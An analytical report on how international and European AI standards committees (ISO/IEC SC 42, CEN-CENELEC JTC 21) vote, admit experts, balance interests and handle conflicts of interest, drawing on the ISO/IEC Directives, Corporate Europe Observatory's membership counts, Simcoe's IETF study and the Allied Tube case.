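Once the chair has found consensus, all National Bodies, including those that do not belong to the committee, have 12 weeks to vote on the enquiry draft. Under clause 2.6.3, the draft passes if at least two thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. Clause 2.7.3 applies the same tests to the final draft, on which National Bodies have six weeks to vote. Abstentions do not count, nor do negative votes without technical comments. The concept of sustained opposition no longer applies in these ballots.

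Suppose 24 P-members and 12 other National Bodies vote on a draft. Seventeen of the P-members (70.8%) approve it, which is enough for the first test. But the other seven P-members and three of the other bodies vote no, so 10 of the 36 votes (27.8%) are negative, which is too many for the draft to pass.

| Change to the vote | P-members in favour | All negative votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 of 24 (70.8%) | 10 of 36 (27.8%) | fails |
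| One outside body votes yes instead of no | 17 of 24 (70.8%) | 9 of 36 (25.0%) | passes |
| One outside body abstains instead of voting no | 17 of 24 (70.8%) | 9 of 35 (25.7%) | fails |
| Two outside bodies abstain instead of voting no | 17 of 24 (70.8%) | 8 of 34 (23.5%) | passes |
| No outside body votes | 17 of 24 (70.8%) | 7 of 24 (29.2%) | fails |

The last row shows that the two-thirds test can be misleading. When only P-members vote, the draft fails if more than a quarter of them vote no, so it needs three quarters in favour. Votes from outside the committee can therefore make a draft pass or fail. A negative vote counts only if it comes with technical reasons, so the draft would pass if two of the outside bodies that voted no had given none. When it is unclear whether a body's comments are technical, the committee manager must contact that body within two weeks, and the technical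 management board takes up the matter if they cannot agree.

Parts 7 and 8 of the 42119 series, on red teaming and generative AI, are easier to approve because they are Technical Specifications. Clause 3.1.2 requires approval by two thirds of the P-members voting and sets no limit on negative votes from all National Bodies. The draft in the example would pass under this rule with the same 17 votes in favour. When an enquiry draft fails, clause 2.6.4 allows the chair to circulate a revised version as a draft Technical Specification. A Technical Specification ranks below an International Standard but can still contain requirements.

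The dispute over Office Open XML, Microsoft's document format, shows how much can change between two votes under these thresholds. In September 2007 the draft met neither threshold, with 53% of P-members' votes in favour and 26% of all votes negative, according to the ISO announcement quoted in Microsoft's *Voting on DIS 29500*. BetaNews' *Microsoft Reports Victory in Preliminary ISO Ballot for Office Open XML* (2007) gives Microsoft's tally of P-members as 17 in favour, 15 against and nine abstaining. Even if all nine had voted yes, the draft would have had only 26 of 41 votes, or 63.4%.

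National Bodies had sent 3,500 comments. After a meeting to address them, the bodies had 30 days to reconsider their votes, and by the end of March 2008 the figures were 75% in favour and 14% negative (ISO, 2008). Revisions to the text or lobbying may have persuaded the bodies that changed sides, and the totals are consistent with either. The draft went through a fast-track procedure under JTC 1's rules at the time, but the thresholds were the same as today's.

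### One disputed clause, from first draft to final vote

In a hypothetical proposal for an International Standard on testing chatbots, the first draft has testers ask each question ten times and count it as failed if any answer is harmful. An expert who works for a developer wants each question asked only once.

The proposer chose ten as the number of attempts. Under clause 2.3.4, proposers provide a first draft if they can and nominate a project leader, whom the committee then appoints. The project leader normally leads the working group's discussions of the document, so the person defending the number may also be running the debate about it. If the committee appoints no separate editor, the project leader also edits the text. An editor has to follow the group's instructions but has room to interpret them after an inconclusive discussion. The editor could plausibly record the group's view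 as either "an appropriate number of attempts" or "ten attempts, unless the tester justifies fewer", but only the second wording would require a tester who made a single attempt to explain why.

The convenor can influence the result through timing. Scheduling a disputed clause for the last half hour of a meeting makes the group more likely to keep the existing text, while reopening it at three meetings in a row gives objectors more chances to change it. The convenor can also rule that the group has already dealt with an objection, and eventually declares consensus on the draft.

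Some approved proposals limit what the group may do. Singapore's proposal for Part 8, for example, ruled out setting a minimum number of prompts directly. Under clause 2.4.3, if the experts agree that a document needs a wider scope or significant technical changes, two thirds of the P-members voting must confirm this. Before any such vote, the convenor or project leader is likely in practice to decide whether requiring a number of attempts is a significant change.

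National Bodies should get their first formal chance to comment at the committee stage. But the convenor or project leader can propose skipping it after consulting the experts, and the chair makes the final decision. Clause 2.5.1 advises against skipping the stage if that could compromise consensus or quality. If the stage goes ahead, the committee manager circulates all the comments within four weeks of the deadline, along with a proposal, made in consultation with the chair and project leader, to discuss the draft at a meeting, circulate a revised version or move on to the enquiry stage.

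The committee must respond to every comment, but it need not accept any of them. A response can be as brief as "The group prefers ten attempts." If two P-members disagree within eight weeks with a proposal to revise the draft or move it to the next stage, the committee has to discuss the draft at a meeting. This threshold is low, and the rule is probably the most useful one in clause 2.5 for a National Body that thinks its comment was handled poorly. At the meeting, the chair sums up the discussion and judges whether there is consensus.

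In the enquiry vote, a National Body that wants a different number cannot make its yes vote conditional on that change. It must either vote no and give technical reasons, or vote yes with a comment and hope that the working group acts on it. During a ballot, clause 1.7.5 bars formal discussion of the text at official meetings and the distribution of positions through official IT tools. National Bodies can still persuade each other privately, which presumably favours those with good contacts abroad.

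After the vote, the working group reviews the comments and advises the chair. Suppose the draft has passed and the group changes ten attempts to one. The chair can register the new text as a final draft or send it out for another eight-week enquiry vote. If the chair registers it as a final draft, National Bodies can no longer amend the number of attempts, because clause 2.7 allows no technical changes at the approval stage and defers their comments to the next review. Two P-members can again force a meeting if they disagree with the chair's decision. If they don't, a country that objects only to the number of attempts must decide whether to reject the entire standard because of it.

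A Technical Specification such as Part 8 has no enquiry stage, and its committee stage is optional. The convenors' judgement that the experts agree may therefore be the only finding of consensus before a single eight-week ballot. However, if the group makes technical changes after that ballot, the P-members have to vote again.

### How commercial stakes affect the time to agreement

The IETF also works by consensus, and researchers can use its public archives to measure how long agreement takes. A working group's chair declares when there is "rough consensus", which implies support from well over half the active participants. A steering group then reviews that finding and asks the whole organisation for comments.

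The economist Timothy Simcoe used these archives to study why the IETF became slower between 1993 and 2003. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2012) links the slowdown to conflicts of interest among participants as the internet became commercial. A standard could favour one company's technology over another's, so companies had reason to hold out for their own. The details below are from the article's 2010 manuscript (Simcoe, 2010).

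Simcoe collected 2,601 drafts that had gone through at least one revision. He measured commercial stakes by the share of email domains on each group's mailing list that ended in .com or .net in the year before a draft first appeared, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Groups with a high ratio might also be slow for other reasons, such as harder technology. To allow for this, he compared standards with informational and experimental documents, which go through the same publication process, often in the same group, but carry no endorsement, so companies have little reason to fight over them.

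Standards took 774 days on average and the comparison documents 595. In the main estimate, each additional percentage point of private-sector participation lengthened the time to agreement on a standard by 7.8 days relative to the comparison documents. Participation rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, which at that rate added 234 days, or nearly eight months, to a typical standard. Drafts with academic or non-profit authors took about a further five months. Simcoe suggests that these authors had less to offer in a compromise, since a large company can give way on one standard in return for support on another.

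The size of the effect depends on the method. It falls to 5.4 days per point when Simcoe compares documents within the same working group, and to 4.2 when he looks only at standards. It rises to 12.3 when he accounts for authors possibly moving contested drafts off the standards track. All the estimates point in the same direction, but eight months is a rough figure. The main estimates also leave out unpublished drafts, although a separate model that includes them gives a similar pattern.

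Email addresses are a crude measure of commercial interest, and companies were not randomly assigned to working groups. The study also measured delay rather than the quality of the standards. It covered compatibility standards, where companies compete to get their own designs adopted. With a safety evaluation standard, developers might all prefer a lenient test. They could then agree quickly, and a short drafting period would not be evidence that the test was sound. The study gives reason to expect delay in SC 42 where developers' interests differ, but it provides no estimate of how much.

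### The case for consensus and the case against

ISO/IEC justify consensus mainly as a condition for standards that people will accept and use widely. Following a standard is voluntary, so if a narrow majority imposed ten attempts per test on unwilling developers, they might all ignore the requirement. This argument is weaker where a law gives the standard legal effect, because developers then have a reason to follow it even if they disagree with it.

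Consensus also helps committees correct mistakes. If the working group has to address every serious objection, one expert who notices that repeated attempts at a question are not independent can stop the others from adopting a faulty formula. Under majority rule, the others could outvote that expert. In Simcoe's theoretical model, some delay also produces a better standard, because proposals improve while participants keep searching. The delay becomes excessive when participants have a stake in a particular proposal and cannot easily compensate each other for giving way.

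Delay is a serious problem for AI standards and has led the European bodies to adopt fast-track measures. Participants can also use delay as a tactic. Under clause 2.1.6, ISO or IEC automatically cancels a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, or the enquiry stage six months before that limit. A committee can obtain one extension of up to 12 months for an International Standard. A participant who wants no standard can therefore block one by prolonging the argument until the project is cancelled, without persuading anyone. Consensus depends on good faith, and Mark Nottingham, who has long worked on internet standards, warns that a participant acting in bad faith can be "catastrophically disruptive".

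The deadline also puts pressure on the committee's leaders, who can declare consensus early or remove whatever is causing the dispute. For example, they can replace a specific number with "an appropriate number of attempts", which everyone can accept because it does not commit them to a figure. Such wording may be right when the evidence does not support any particular number. If its only purpose is to end an argument, the committee meets its deadline but leaves each tester to decide the disputed question.

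Farrell and Simcoe, in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, analyse this kind of bargaining as a war of attrition, in which the side that holds out longest wins. If those with better proposals hold out longer, the process selects for quality but causes delay, and choosing at random straight away would sometimes work better. They find that a neutral outsider who can break deadlocks may improve on both methods, even without knowing which proposal is best. An ISO or IEC chair has some of the powers this role needs. However, clause 1.8.2 requires the chair to be neutral only between countries, and the deadlock over the number of attempts is between a developer and its critics.

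## How experts are admitted and who sits on the committees

A National Body or a liaison organisation must appoint the experts who help write ISO and IEC standards; individuals cannot apply directly. Clause 1.12 of the Directives, which governs working groups, sets no test of expertise. These groups do not vote, so a company gains no formal power by sending a second expert. But the number of seats a single interest can fill still matters, because a convenor is likely to think the group is closer to agreement when five people support a proposal than when two do.

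### Appointment through a National Body

Most experts are put forward by a mirror committee, the national group that follows an international committee's work and agrees the country's position. JTC 21 recruits in the same way. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, Davenport asked for more input to the working group he convenes, especially on the governance of datasets. He advised readers to seek nomination through their national standards body, but said they could also email him suggestions. A convenor who is short of help has reason to welcome almost anyone willing to do the work.

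In ISO and IEC, observer countries can comment on drafts and attend committee meetings, but they cannot appoint experts to write the text.

Under clause 1.12.1, experts act "in a personal capacity" and do not officially represent the National Body that appointed them. A British expert may argue in the working group for ten attempts per question even if BSI later votes for one attempt. ISO/IEC recommend that experts keep in close contact with their National Body but do not require them to follow its position. The clause does not mention the expert's employer, whose interests fall under the conflict-of-interest rules.

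An expert must be registered in the ISO or IEC directory to take part. A convenor can also invite a guest with special knowledge to up to two meetings, after notifying the guest's National Body. For example, a group might invite a biologist to advise on one clause about dangerous questions. To attend a third meeting, the biologist would have to be an appointed expert.

Under clause 1.12.3, convenors should regularly check for persistently inactive experts, but the clause does not specify how many missed meetings count as inactivity. If the National Body gives no satisfactory answer, the central office removes the expert, and that National Body cannot reappoint them to the group for a year. The procedure applies only to experts whom P-members appointed, and it covers absence, not bias.

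### Fees and membership in the mirror committees

The rules for joining a mirror committee differ by country. In the United States, ANSI leaves the mirror committee for SC 42 to INCITS, a standards organisation for information technology.

| Body | Who can join | Annual fee |
|---|---|---|
| INCITS (United States) | US-based organisations that the standards affect, with one vote each | yes |
| BSI (United Kingdom) | Mainly people nominated by an organisation, such as a trade association, professional body or consumer group | no |
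| DIN (Germany) | Experts from the interested groups, which should be represented in reasonable proportion | yes |

A fee is trivial for a large developer but may deter a small charity. Removing it does not seem to be enough to bring in many civil society members. BSI charges nothing, but only two of the 89 members of its AI committee came from civil society, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors corporate lobbying. More than half came from industry and one in five were academics.

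The other national committees the group could examine had a similar makeup. In France, industry again had more than half the seats, academics and researchers had 18%, and civil society 4%. The Dutch committee listed 52 members, 30 of them from industry, and included more branches of the electronics company Philips than civil society organisations. Few countries publish membership lists, so these three may not be typical.

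Giving each country one vote can magnify this kind of imbalance. If consumer groups held 4% of the seats in every mirror committee in Europe, they would be too few to decide any country's position and might end up with no national votes, while an interest with a modest majority on every committee could shape all of them. Mirror committees usually seek consensus, which gives a small group some protection, because the National Body may have to abstain if the group holds out.

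### Liaison organisations

An international association can bypass the mirror committees by becoming a liaison organisation. Clause 1.17 sorts these organisations into three categories.

| Category | Who is eligible | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| A | Non-profit membership organisations, open to members worldwide or across a broad region | Attend committee meetings, comment, propose projects and appoint experts, who may lead working groups |
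| B | Intergovernmental organisations | Read documents, comment and observe committee meetings |
| C | Non-profit organisations with relevant technical competence | Take part in one working group, without leading it |

Applicants must also have a process for consulting their stakeholders and reaching consensus on what they submit. The central office asks the National Body of the country where the applicant has its headquarters whether it objects, and the technical management board deals with any objection. Two thirds of the committee's P-members who vote must then approve the application. The committee must also review its liaisons regularly, which gives members a chance to end any that contribute nothing.

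Developers cannot become liaison organisations because they are businesses, but their associations can under clause 1.17, which includes manufacturers' associations and industrial consortia. A developer's employee might therefore join a working group through a consortium while colleagues join through National Bodies.

A consumer organisation applying for liaison status needs the support of two thirds of the countries voting, whereas a developer's employee needs only one National Body willing to nominate them. The consumer organisation's staff can also take the national route if they find a mirror committee that will nominate them. The liaison vote does let a committee refuse an industry front organisation.

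### One employer, several countries

A company with offices in several countries can join each country's mirror committee and seek a nomination from each. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Corporate Europe Observatory that she had seen an expert defend a comment from another country's expert who worked for the same company. An anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Some sources suggested that large companies pay consultants to join mirror committees in countries where they have no office.

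These accounts make it likely that the practice exists, but they do not show how common it is. Colleagues may also agree because they have seen the same test results. A convenor could mistake their shared view for seven independent opinions.

Clause 1.12 does not prevent this. It recommends that working groups stay reasonably small and allows the committee to limit how many experts each P-member and liaison organisation appoints, but it does not provide for a limit per company. A limit per country may help a multinational. If a group allows two experts from each of 20 countries, a developer that obtains one nomination in each of 12 countries holds 12 of the 40 seats, or 30%. A university that works in one country can hold at most two. The IETF's nominating committee avoids this problem by limiting how many members can share an affiliation, as described earlier.

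Multiple nominations help a company less in a ballot, because it must persuade each mirror committee separately. Company employees can also head national delegations. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three delegations to JTC 21, including Ireland's. One JTC 21 expert told the Observatory that "the real influence is in how you say things." A head of delegation has to present the position the mirror committee agreed, but can do so with more or less enthusiasm.

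On 6 October 2026 the European Commission proposed a rule that would let it limit participation in European standards for sensitive products, case by case, to entities from the EU or like-minded countries, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas quiere evitar que China domine el diseño de los estándares técnicos* (2026). The article gives defence as an example of a sensitive sector. The restriction would not stop an eligible company from sending people through a dozen countries. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to approve the proposal.

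### Counting the members of JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the people on JTC 21, whose standards can carry legal weight in the EU. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore compiled its own list of 143 names. It searched LinkedIn for people who said they belonged to the committee, then added others whom colleagues had named in posts and a few it found through conference biographies and similar pages.

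| Affiliation | People | Share of 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies made up 55% of the members. More than half the corporate members worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most European companies had one representative, while IBM, Microsoft and Huawei had four current employees each and Amazon had two. By this count, a handful of American companies are better represented than almost anyone else, but they do not hold most of the seats.

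The group acknowledged that its list was incomplete and that it could not confirm every person's membership. It saw no reason to think that some kinds of people were more likely than others to report their membership. That seems doubtful, because consultants, who can win clients by advertising committee work on LinkedIn, have more to gain from mentioning it than civil servants do.

The share from corporations and consultancies could change considerably if the missing members were counted. The Commission told the group that there were more than 200 experts, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts the total at more than 300, so many are missing even if all 143 people were members.

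| Total membership | Share if none of the others came from companies or consultancies | Share if all of them did |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 39% | 68% |
| 300 | 26% | 78% |

Neither extreme is likely, but the count cannot establish on its own that business has a majority.

The Commission at first accepted that industry was still in the majority. It told Corporate Europe Observatory that this was "a functional feature" of highly technical standards and that civil society was clearly better represented than in other areas of safety regulation.

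In February 2026 the European Commission gave a different account to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It said it had no official statistics, but cited a survey that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025. According to that survey, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half the experts.

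Both surveys could be describing much the same committee. Corporate Europe Observatory counted consultants as business, while the questionnaire had a category for independents, which some consultants may have chosen. Without consultancies, corporations make up only 38% of the 143 names. The committee may also have changed in the months between the two counts, and people who care about inclusiveness may have been more likely to answer a questionnaire about it.

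Outsiders cannot settle the matter because the results are on a login-only platform and the Commission did not give a response rate. Even that platform's membership list shows only which National Body appointed each expert. The committee's composition was still among the transparency concerns under discussion in April 2026, according to the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

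The number of seats is also a poor measure of who does the work. An officer of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people kept track of the subject and at most five wrote the standards. A useful count would also cover who drafts text and who attends regularly.

### What is known about SC 42

Much less information is available about SC 42, although it is far larger. The most recent figures Corporate Europe Observatory found on who takes part in ISO and IEC came from a 2004 study, 13 years before SC 42 existed. In that study of ISO, industry and consultants together made up half the participants, academics and researchers less than a tenth, and NGOs 3%. People who had worked in both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that SC 42 was less diverse than JTC 21 and consisted almost entirely of large technology companies. SC 42 may well be less diverse,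 but it also includes academics and public officials, so "almost entirely" is probably an exaggeration.

Slightly more is known about who edits the standards. In autumn 2024, JTC 21 published an overview of its projects that named the editors of seven ISO/IEC standards. Six of the seven editors represented companies, including two from Microsoft and one from IBM. This is a small sample, but an editor has far more influence over wording than an ordinary committee member.

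The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard on how organisations should manage AI, suggests that membership can affect content. The standard treats risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the EU's AI Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. An expert who sat on both committees said that nobody in SC 42 had challenged this approach until JTC 21 considered using the standard to support a law. The Commission later judged the standard unsuitable for that purpose. But JTC 21 had a different task as well as different members, so the case does not show that a more diverse SC 42 would have chosen another definition.

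### The cost of taking part

Experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels or find someone who will, and they also need time for the work. Natalia Giorgi, who represents the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), told Corporate Europe Observatory that gathering her side's comments while attending meetings was a full-time job. Another participant, from a non-profit organisation, needed nine months just to get access to the documents. A large developer can spread this work across a standards department whose staff already know the procedures.

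The EU pays four organisations to represent interests that would otherwise struggle to take part in standards work. The grants cover work on every subject, so AI gets only part of the money.

| Organisation | Represents | Average EU grant per year |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small and medium-sized firms | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 |
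| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

The money seems to make a difference. According to the Commission, ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, and ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. Small Business Standards convenes the group drafting the standards on risk management and quality management. ECOS seems only to follow the AI work.

Funding does not give any of the four a vote. Members of civil society told Corporate Europe Observatory that they could influence working groups by participating actively, but the national delegations vote on the drafts. The four also have no automatic right to join ISO or IEC committees, and Dornier pointed out that joining would require twice the resources. JTC 21 takes much of its material from international standards, so a group that can afford only the European meetings may join the discussion after SC 42 has chosen the basic definitions.

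Alejandro Moledo del Río of the European Disability Forum told a hearing that disabled people face accessibility barriers as well as financial ones, and that unequal access is a particular problem at national level, according to a summary by the EU advisory body EESC (2026). ECOS's *EU Standardisation Regulation* (2025) likewise reports that civil society still faces barriers to meaningful participation. The Forum and ECOS both want better access for groups like themselves, but their accounts are consistent with the low civil society numbers in the French and British committees.

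There is less evidence on poorer countries. Judging by the Directives, formal membership need not cost much. A P-member loses its status if it has no experts and misses two committee meetings in a row, but attending online counts. It can also lose its status by failing to vote on a formal ballot, though it may abstain, and it gets a reminder with four weeks to reply. A National Body with a tiny staff could therefore keep its seat mainly by attending online and abstaining. To influence a draft, it would have to pay specialists to read the text and join calls, possibly in the middle of the night. These demands may help explain why neither Africa nor Latin America had a convenor in SC 42 in 2024.

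According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), anyone based in a CEN or CENELEC country who has a stake in a draft European standard can comment on it during the public enquiry without joining a national standards body. But someone who objects to the number of attempts per question, for example, can only request a change at that stage, and cannot argue for it in committee unless a National Body sends them.

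The Commission's proposal of October 2026 would reduce some of these costs by requiring National Bodies to charge small firms less for taking part, according to Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that standards bodies would also have stronger duties to ensure that civil society, academics and public authorities take part. Lower fees would help most in countries where fees are high, but the British figures suggest that they would fill few seats unless people's time is also funded.

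### Rules that limit one interest's share

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that involving industry in writing standards could weaken the limits on AI agents. The Commission defends industry's involvement on the grounds that the work requires its technical knowledge and that companies are the main users of the results. A balance rule is a compromise between these views, since it admits companies but limits their share of the seats.

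ANSI's Essential Requirements contain the best-known rule on balancing committee membership. They apply to bodies that want their documents recognised as American National Standards. Each body must classify the members of the group that approves a standard by interest, typically as producers, users or general interest. By the traditional criteria, no category should hold a majority, or more than one third of the membership for safety-related standards.

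By that measure, the corporate share of the names in the JTC 21 count, 38%, would be within the ordinary limit but above the limit for safety. Corporations and consultancies together would exceed both limits. The comparison is rough, because JTC 21 does not work under ANSI's rules and a hospital supplier that buys AI would count as a user rather than a producer.

The classification also allows a committee made up entirely of people from business. Suppose a safety committee has 12 members, of whom four work for developers, four for companies that buy AI and four for consultancies counted as general interest. The committee passes because no category has more than a third of the seats. Consumers and workers would have no representatives unless the body defined narrower categories and recruited people to fill them.

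ANSI's limits are also flexible. A body that fails to meet them must seek participants from the missing interests, but it need not remove any members, and ANSI can approve a different formula. A separate rule forbids any single interest, person or organisation to dominate the process, but the body has to test for dominance only if someone affected complains in writing.

The US government has a looser rule. In Circular A-119, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless using them would be unlawful or impractical. The body that writes such a standard should involve a broad range of parties and let no single interest dominate decisions. The OMB sets no percentage, so each agency has to judge what counts as dominance.

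ISO and IEC leave the balance of interests to the National Bodies, which are responsible under clause 1.7.1 of the ISO/IEC Directives for taking account of "all relevant interests at their national level". The Directives do not limit any interest's share of a mirror committee, and clause 1.12 does not limit it in a working group. For advisory groups, clause 1.13.2 requires committees to bear in mind sufficient representation of affected interests and to consider equitable participation. Advisory groups may not draft standards, and the groups that do have no equivalent requirement.

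Leaving balance to the countries is practical because National Bodies know their own experts better than an international committee does. The committee would struggle to decide whether a Japanese professor with industry funding belongs in the same category as a German engineer. But a National Body can balance only its own committee. If 20 countries each send one expert from industry, the working group will contain only industry experts, even though each country's choice may be defensible.

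### The steel industry's 230 recruits

A dispute over electrical conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings, shows what can happen when anyone who pays can vote. The US National Fire Protection Association publishes the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopt as law. In 1980 the code allowed steel conduit, and Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, proposed allowing plastic too. An expert panel supported the change, which then went to a vote at the association's annual meeting.

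Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, worked with other steel interests to defeat it. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote. Allied brought in 155 of them, including employees from divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. The steel group spent more than $100,000 on membership, registration and travel. Its leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when and how to vote, and none of the recruits spoke to explain their opposition.

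The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. Without the 230 recruits, it would have passed easily. Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which concluded that the steel group had circumvented the rules without breaking them.

Indian Head then sued under antitrust law, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, which the law tripled. Allied argued that it was immune because it had been trying to influence legislation, which companies may do even for anticompetitive reasons. In 1988 the Supreme Court rejected this defence by seven votes to two in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*. It held that the association could not be treated as a legislature because it was a private body whose members included people with economic incentives to restrain competition. Companies may still argue for their interests in such a body with evidence and technical reasons, but they risk liability if they fill it with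 voters who share their interest in keeping a rival out.

Countries cast the votes in SC 42, so a company could not pack a ballot there in quite this way. It would have to recruit in the mirror committees instead. INCITS's rule of one vote per organisation would stop a developer from enrolling 155 employees as voters in its committee, but not from encouraging its suppliers and customers to join.

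Antitrust law is also a limited safeguard for a safety test. Indian Head could sue because it had lost sales. If developers filled a committee to get a lenient test that suited all of them, there might be no excluded competitor to sue. Members of the public would be at risk, but they would find it much harder to show the kind of injury that antitrust law compensates.

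## Rules on conflicts of interest

A commercial tie can be much harder to see in a working group on AI testing than it was when a steel company's employees opposed plastic conduit and everyone in the hall could guess why. A professor may own a developer's shares, or a consultant may have a developer as a client. Standards bodies can require people to disclose such a tie or stand aside from decisions it affects, or can refuse to appoint them.

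### Disclosure, recusal and exclusion

IEEE relies mainly on disclosure. Under the *Standards Board Bylaws* of its standards arm, IEEE SA, every participant "shall disclose his or her affiliation(s)", including any employer. After disclosing, participants can still argue and vote on equal terms.

Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, a criminal statute, forbids federal officials to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they have a financial interest, unless an exemption or waiver applies. The interests of a spouse, or of a company with which the official is negotiating for a job, also count. Someone at the American institute in NAAIMES who owned a large block of a developer's shares could therefore keep the post but would have to recuse themselves from any test of that developer's models.

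The US National Academies are private institutions that advise the government on science under a charter from Congress. According to an appendix in their *Optimizing the Process for Establishing the Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2017), their policy "prohibits the appointment of an individual to a committee" if that person has a relevant conflict, with one exception.

Suppose an expert who works for a developer wants testers to ask each question only once. Under a disclosure rule, the expert can argue for this, but the rest of the group knows who pays them. Under a recusal rule, they leave the room while the group discusses that clause. Under an exclusion rule, they can't join the group. Recusal works best when a conflict affects one item on a long agenda. Almost every clause in a standard on testing chatbots affects developers, so a developer's employee would have to sit out most of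 the work.

### What the ISO and IEC codes require

Under clause 0.7 f of the ISO/IEC Directives, everyone who takes part in ISO/IEC work must follow the ISO Code of Ethics and Conduct and the IEC Code of conduct. Both apply in SC 42.

ISO adopted its code in February 2023 to replace three earlier ones, according to *ISO adopts new Code of Ethics and Conduct*, a notice from KAN, a German commission on workplace safety and standards. *ISO & IEC Codes of Conduct*, an ISO/IEC slide that summarises the two organisations' codes for participants in JTC 1, includes the instruction to "declare actual and potential conflicts of interest and manage them appropriately".

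The March 2021 edition of the IEC code does not contain this principle, although the slide attributes it to both codes. Under IEC (2021), participants should make their role in the committee clear and promptly disclose any patents, held by them or their organisation, that affect a standard. The patent rule does not cover a developer's interest in an easy test. The code also forbids withholding information that a committee needs for a full and fair discussion, which on a generous reading might cover an undisclosed client. IEC may have revised its code since 2021, or whoever wrote the slide may have applied ISO's wording to both organisations. ISO's principle would apply in SC 42 either way.

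A convenor who works for a developer therefore probably has to declare that employment, at least where the group's work could affect the employer. This is a weaker duty than having to set aside the employer's position. The Directives tell chairs and convenors to set aside only a national position, and the 2021 IEC code does not extend that duty to an employer's position. The code arguably encourages the opposite, since it tells participants to be ready to represent the views of their "constituency", which an employee may well take to mean the company.

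Only a small group, the representatives of category C liaisons, has anything close to a duty to set aside an employer's position. Under clause 1.17.4.2, they must "divest themselves of positions other than those of their liaison organization". A developer's employee who joined through such an organisation would therefore have to set aside the company's view, but would have no such explicit duty if appointed by a National Body.

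Both organisations have procedures for handling breaches. ISO's *Guidance and Process for Addressing Misconduct and Breaches* (2020), which predates the current ISO code, covers National Bodies, delegates, experts, committee leaders and ISO's own staff. IEC's *Guidance and Process for Addressing Misconduct and Breaches of the Code of Conduct* (2021) covers similar groups, and both documents apply to conduct between meetings and at social events. IEC also requires a reminder of its code at the start of every committee and working group meeting, which would be a natural time to ask for declarations of interest.

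The Directives' clauses on chairs, working groups and meetings do not specify who should receive a declaration of a conflict, who decides whether the conflict is serious, or when a convenor should hand a discussion to someone else. The instruction to manage conflicts "appropriately" leaves these decisions to the people involved. ISO gives more detailed advice to others in *Conflict of interest in organizations* (ISO 37009), a guidance standard with separate parts on identifying, disclosing, assessing and resolving a conflict, and on monitoring it afterwards.

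ISO and IEC already publish participants' affiliations for International Workshop Agreements, which are quicker to produce than other documents and can be written by participants whom no National Body has appointed. Annex N requires each agreement to list the organisations that took part and their countries. Organisers may also restrict attendance, for example to two people per company. Neither rule applies to the working groups that draft the 42119 series. Under the IEC code, participants are to protect each other's personal information, and a committee might give this as a reason not to name employers. Listing organisations without people's names avoids most of that difficulty.

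### What participants may say in public

Clause 5.7 bars the media from all committee and working group meetings and prohibits participants from "comment[ing] publicly on the discussions, positions, or contributions made by others". Only the meeting's leaders may speak publicly about the consensus it reached, and only as part of an official press activity. The central office issues all official press releases and has final approval of their content. If the committee manager or another official records a meeting, clause 5.6 requires them to keep the recording confidential and destroy it once the minutes are approved.

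An expert can apparently explain their own view of a draft, as long as they keep committee documents confidential. For example, they may say that they favour ten attempts per question, but they may not say in an interview that five colleagues argued for one attempt, or that all five work for the same developer. They can raise that concern in the meeting, report it under the codes or take it to their National Body, and the people they tell then decide whether it goes any further.

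There are good reasons for the rule. People change their minds more easily when nobody will quote their first opinion, and an engineer may be more willing to concede that a test is too lenient if their employer will not read about it in a newspaper. But the rule makes a declaration of interests much less useful, because only people who attended the meeting or read the minutes know about a conflict declared there. A journalist or a member of parliament can criticise the published standard, but can learn little about who argued for its weakest clause unless a participant breaks the rule.

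An anonymous expert gave Corporate Europe Observatory its account of seven people with the same line manager. If the same happened in SC 42, an expert who described it publicly under their own name would risk a complaint. But the chair or a convenor could talk about the outcome at an official press event, even if they worked for the company involved.

IEEE is less restrictive. Its standards meetings are open to all interested parties, and under IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* participants may discuss standards work in any media if they make clear that the opinions are their own. But IEEE restricts recording in much the same way as ISO and IEC.

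### Affiliation and dominance in IEEE

IEEE SA defines a person's affiliations to include anyone who has supported their participation, financially or materially, or will do so. A consultant whose client pays for the trip must therefore name both the client and the consultancy. A confidentiality agreement does not exempt them, because the bylaws expressly rule out any "conflicting obligation" as a reason not to disclose.

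Participants give their affiliations when they sign in, and the minutes list them beside each name. If ownership could matter, as when a large developer owns a participant's small firm, they must also name the ultimate parent company. Participants cannot earn voting rights until they disclose their affiliations. Those who make a materially false disclosure lose their membership or ballot, and IEEE SA can extend other penalties to their affiliated companies.

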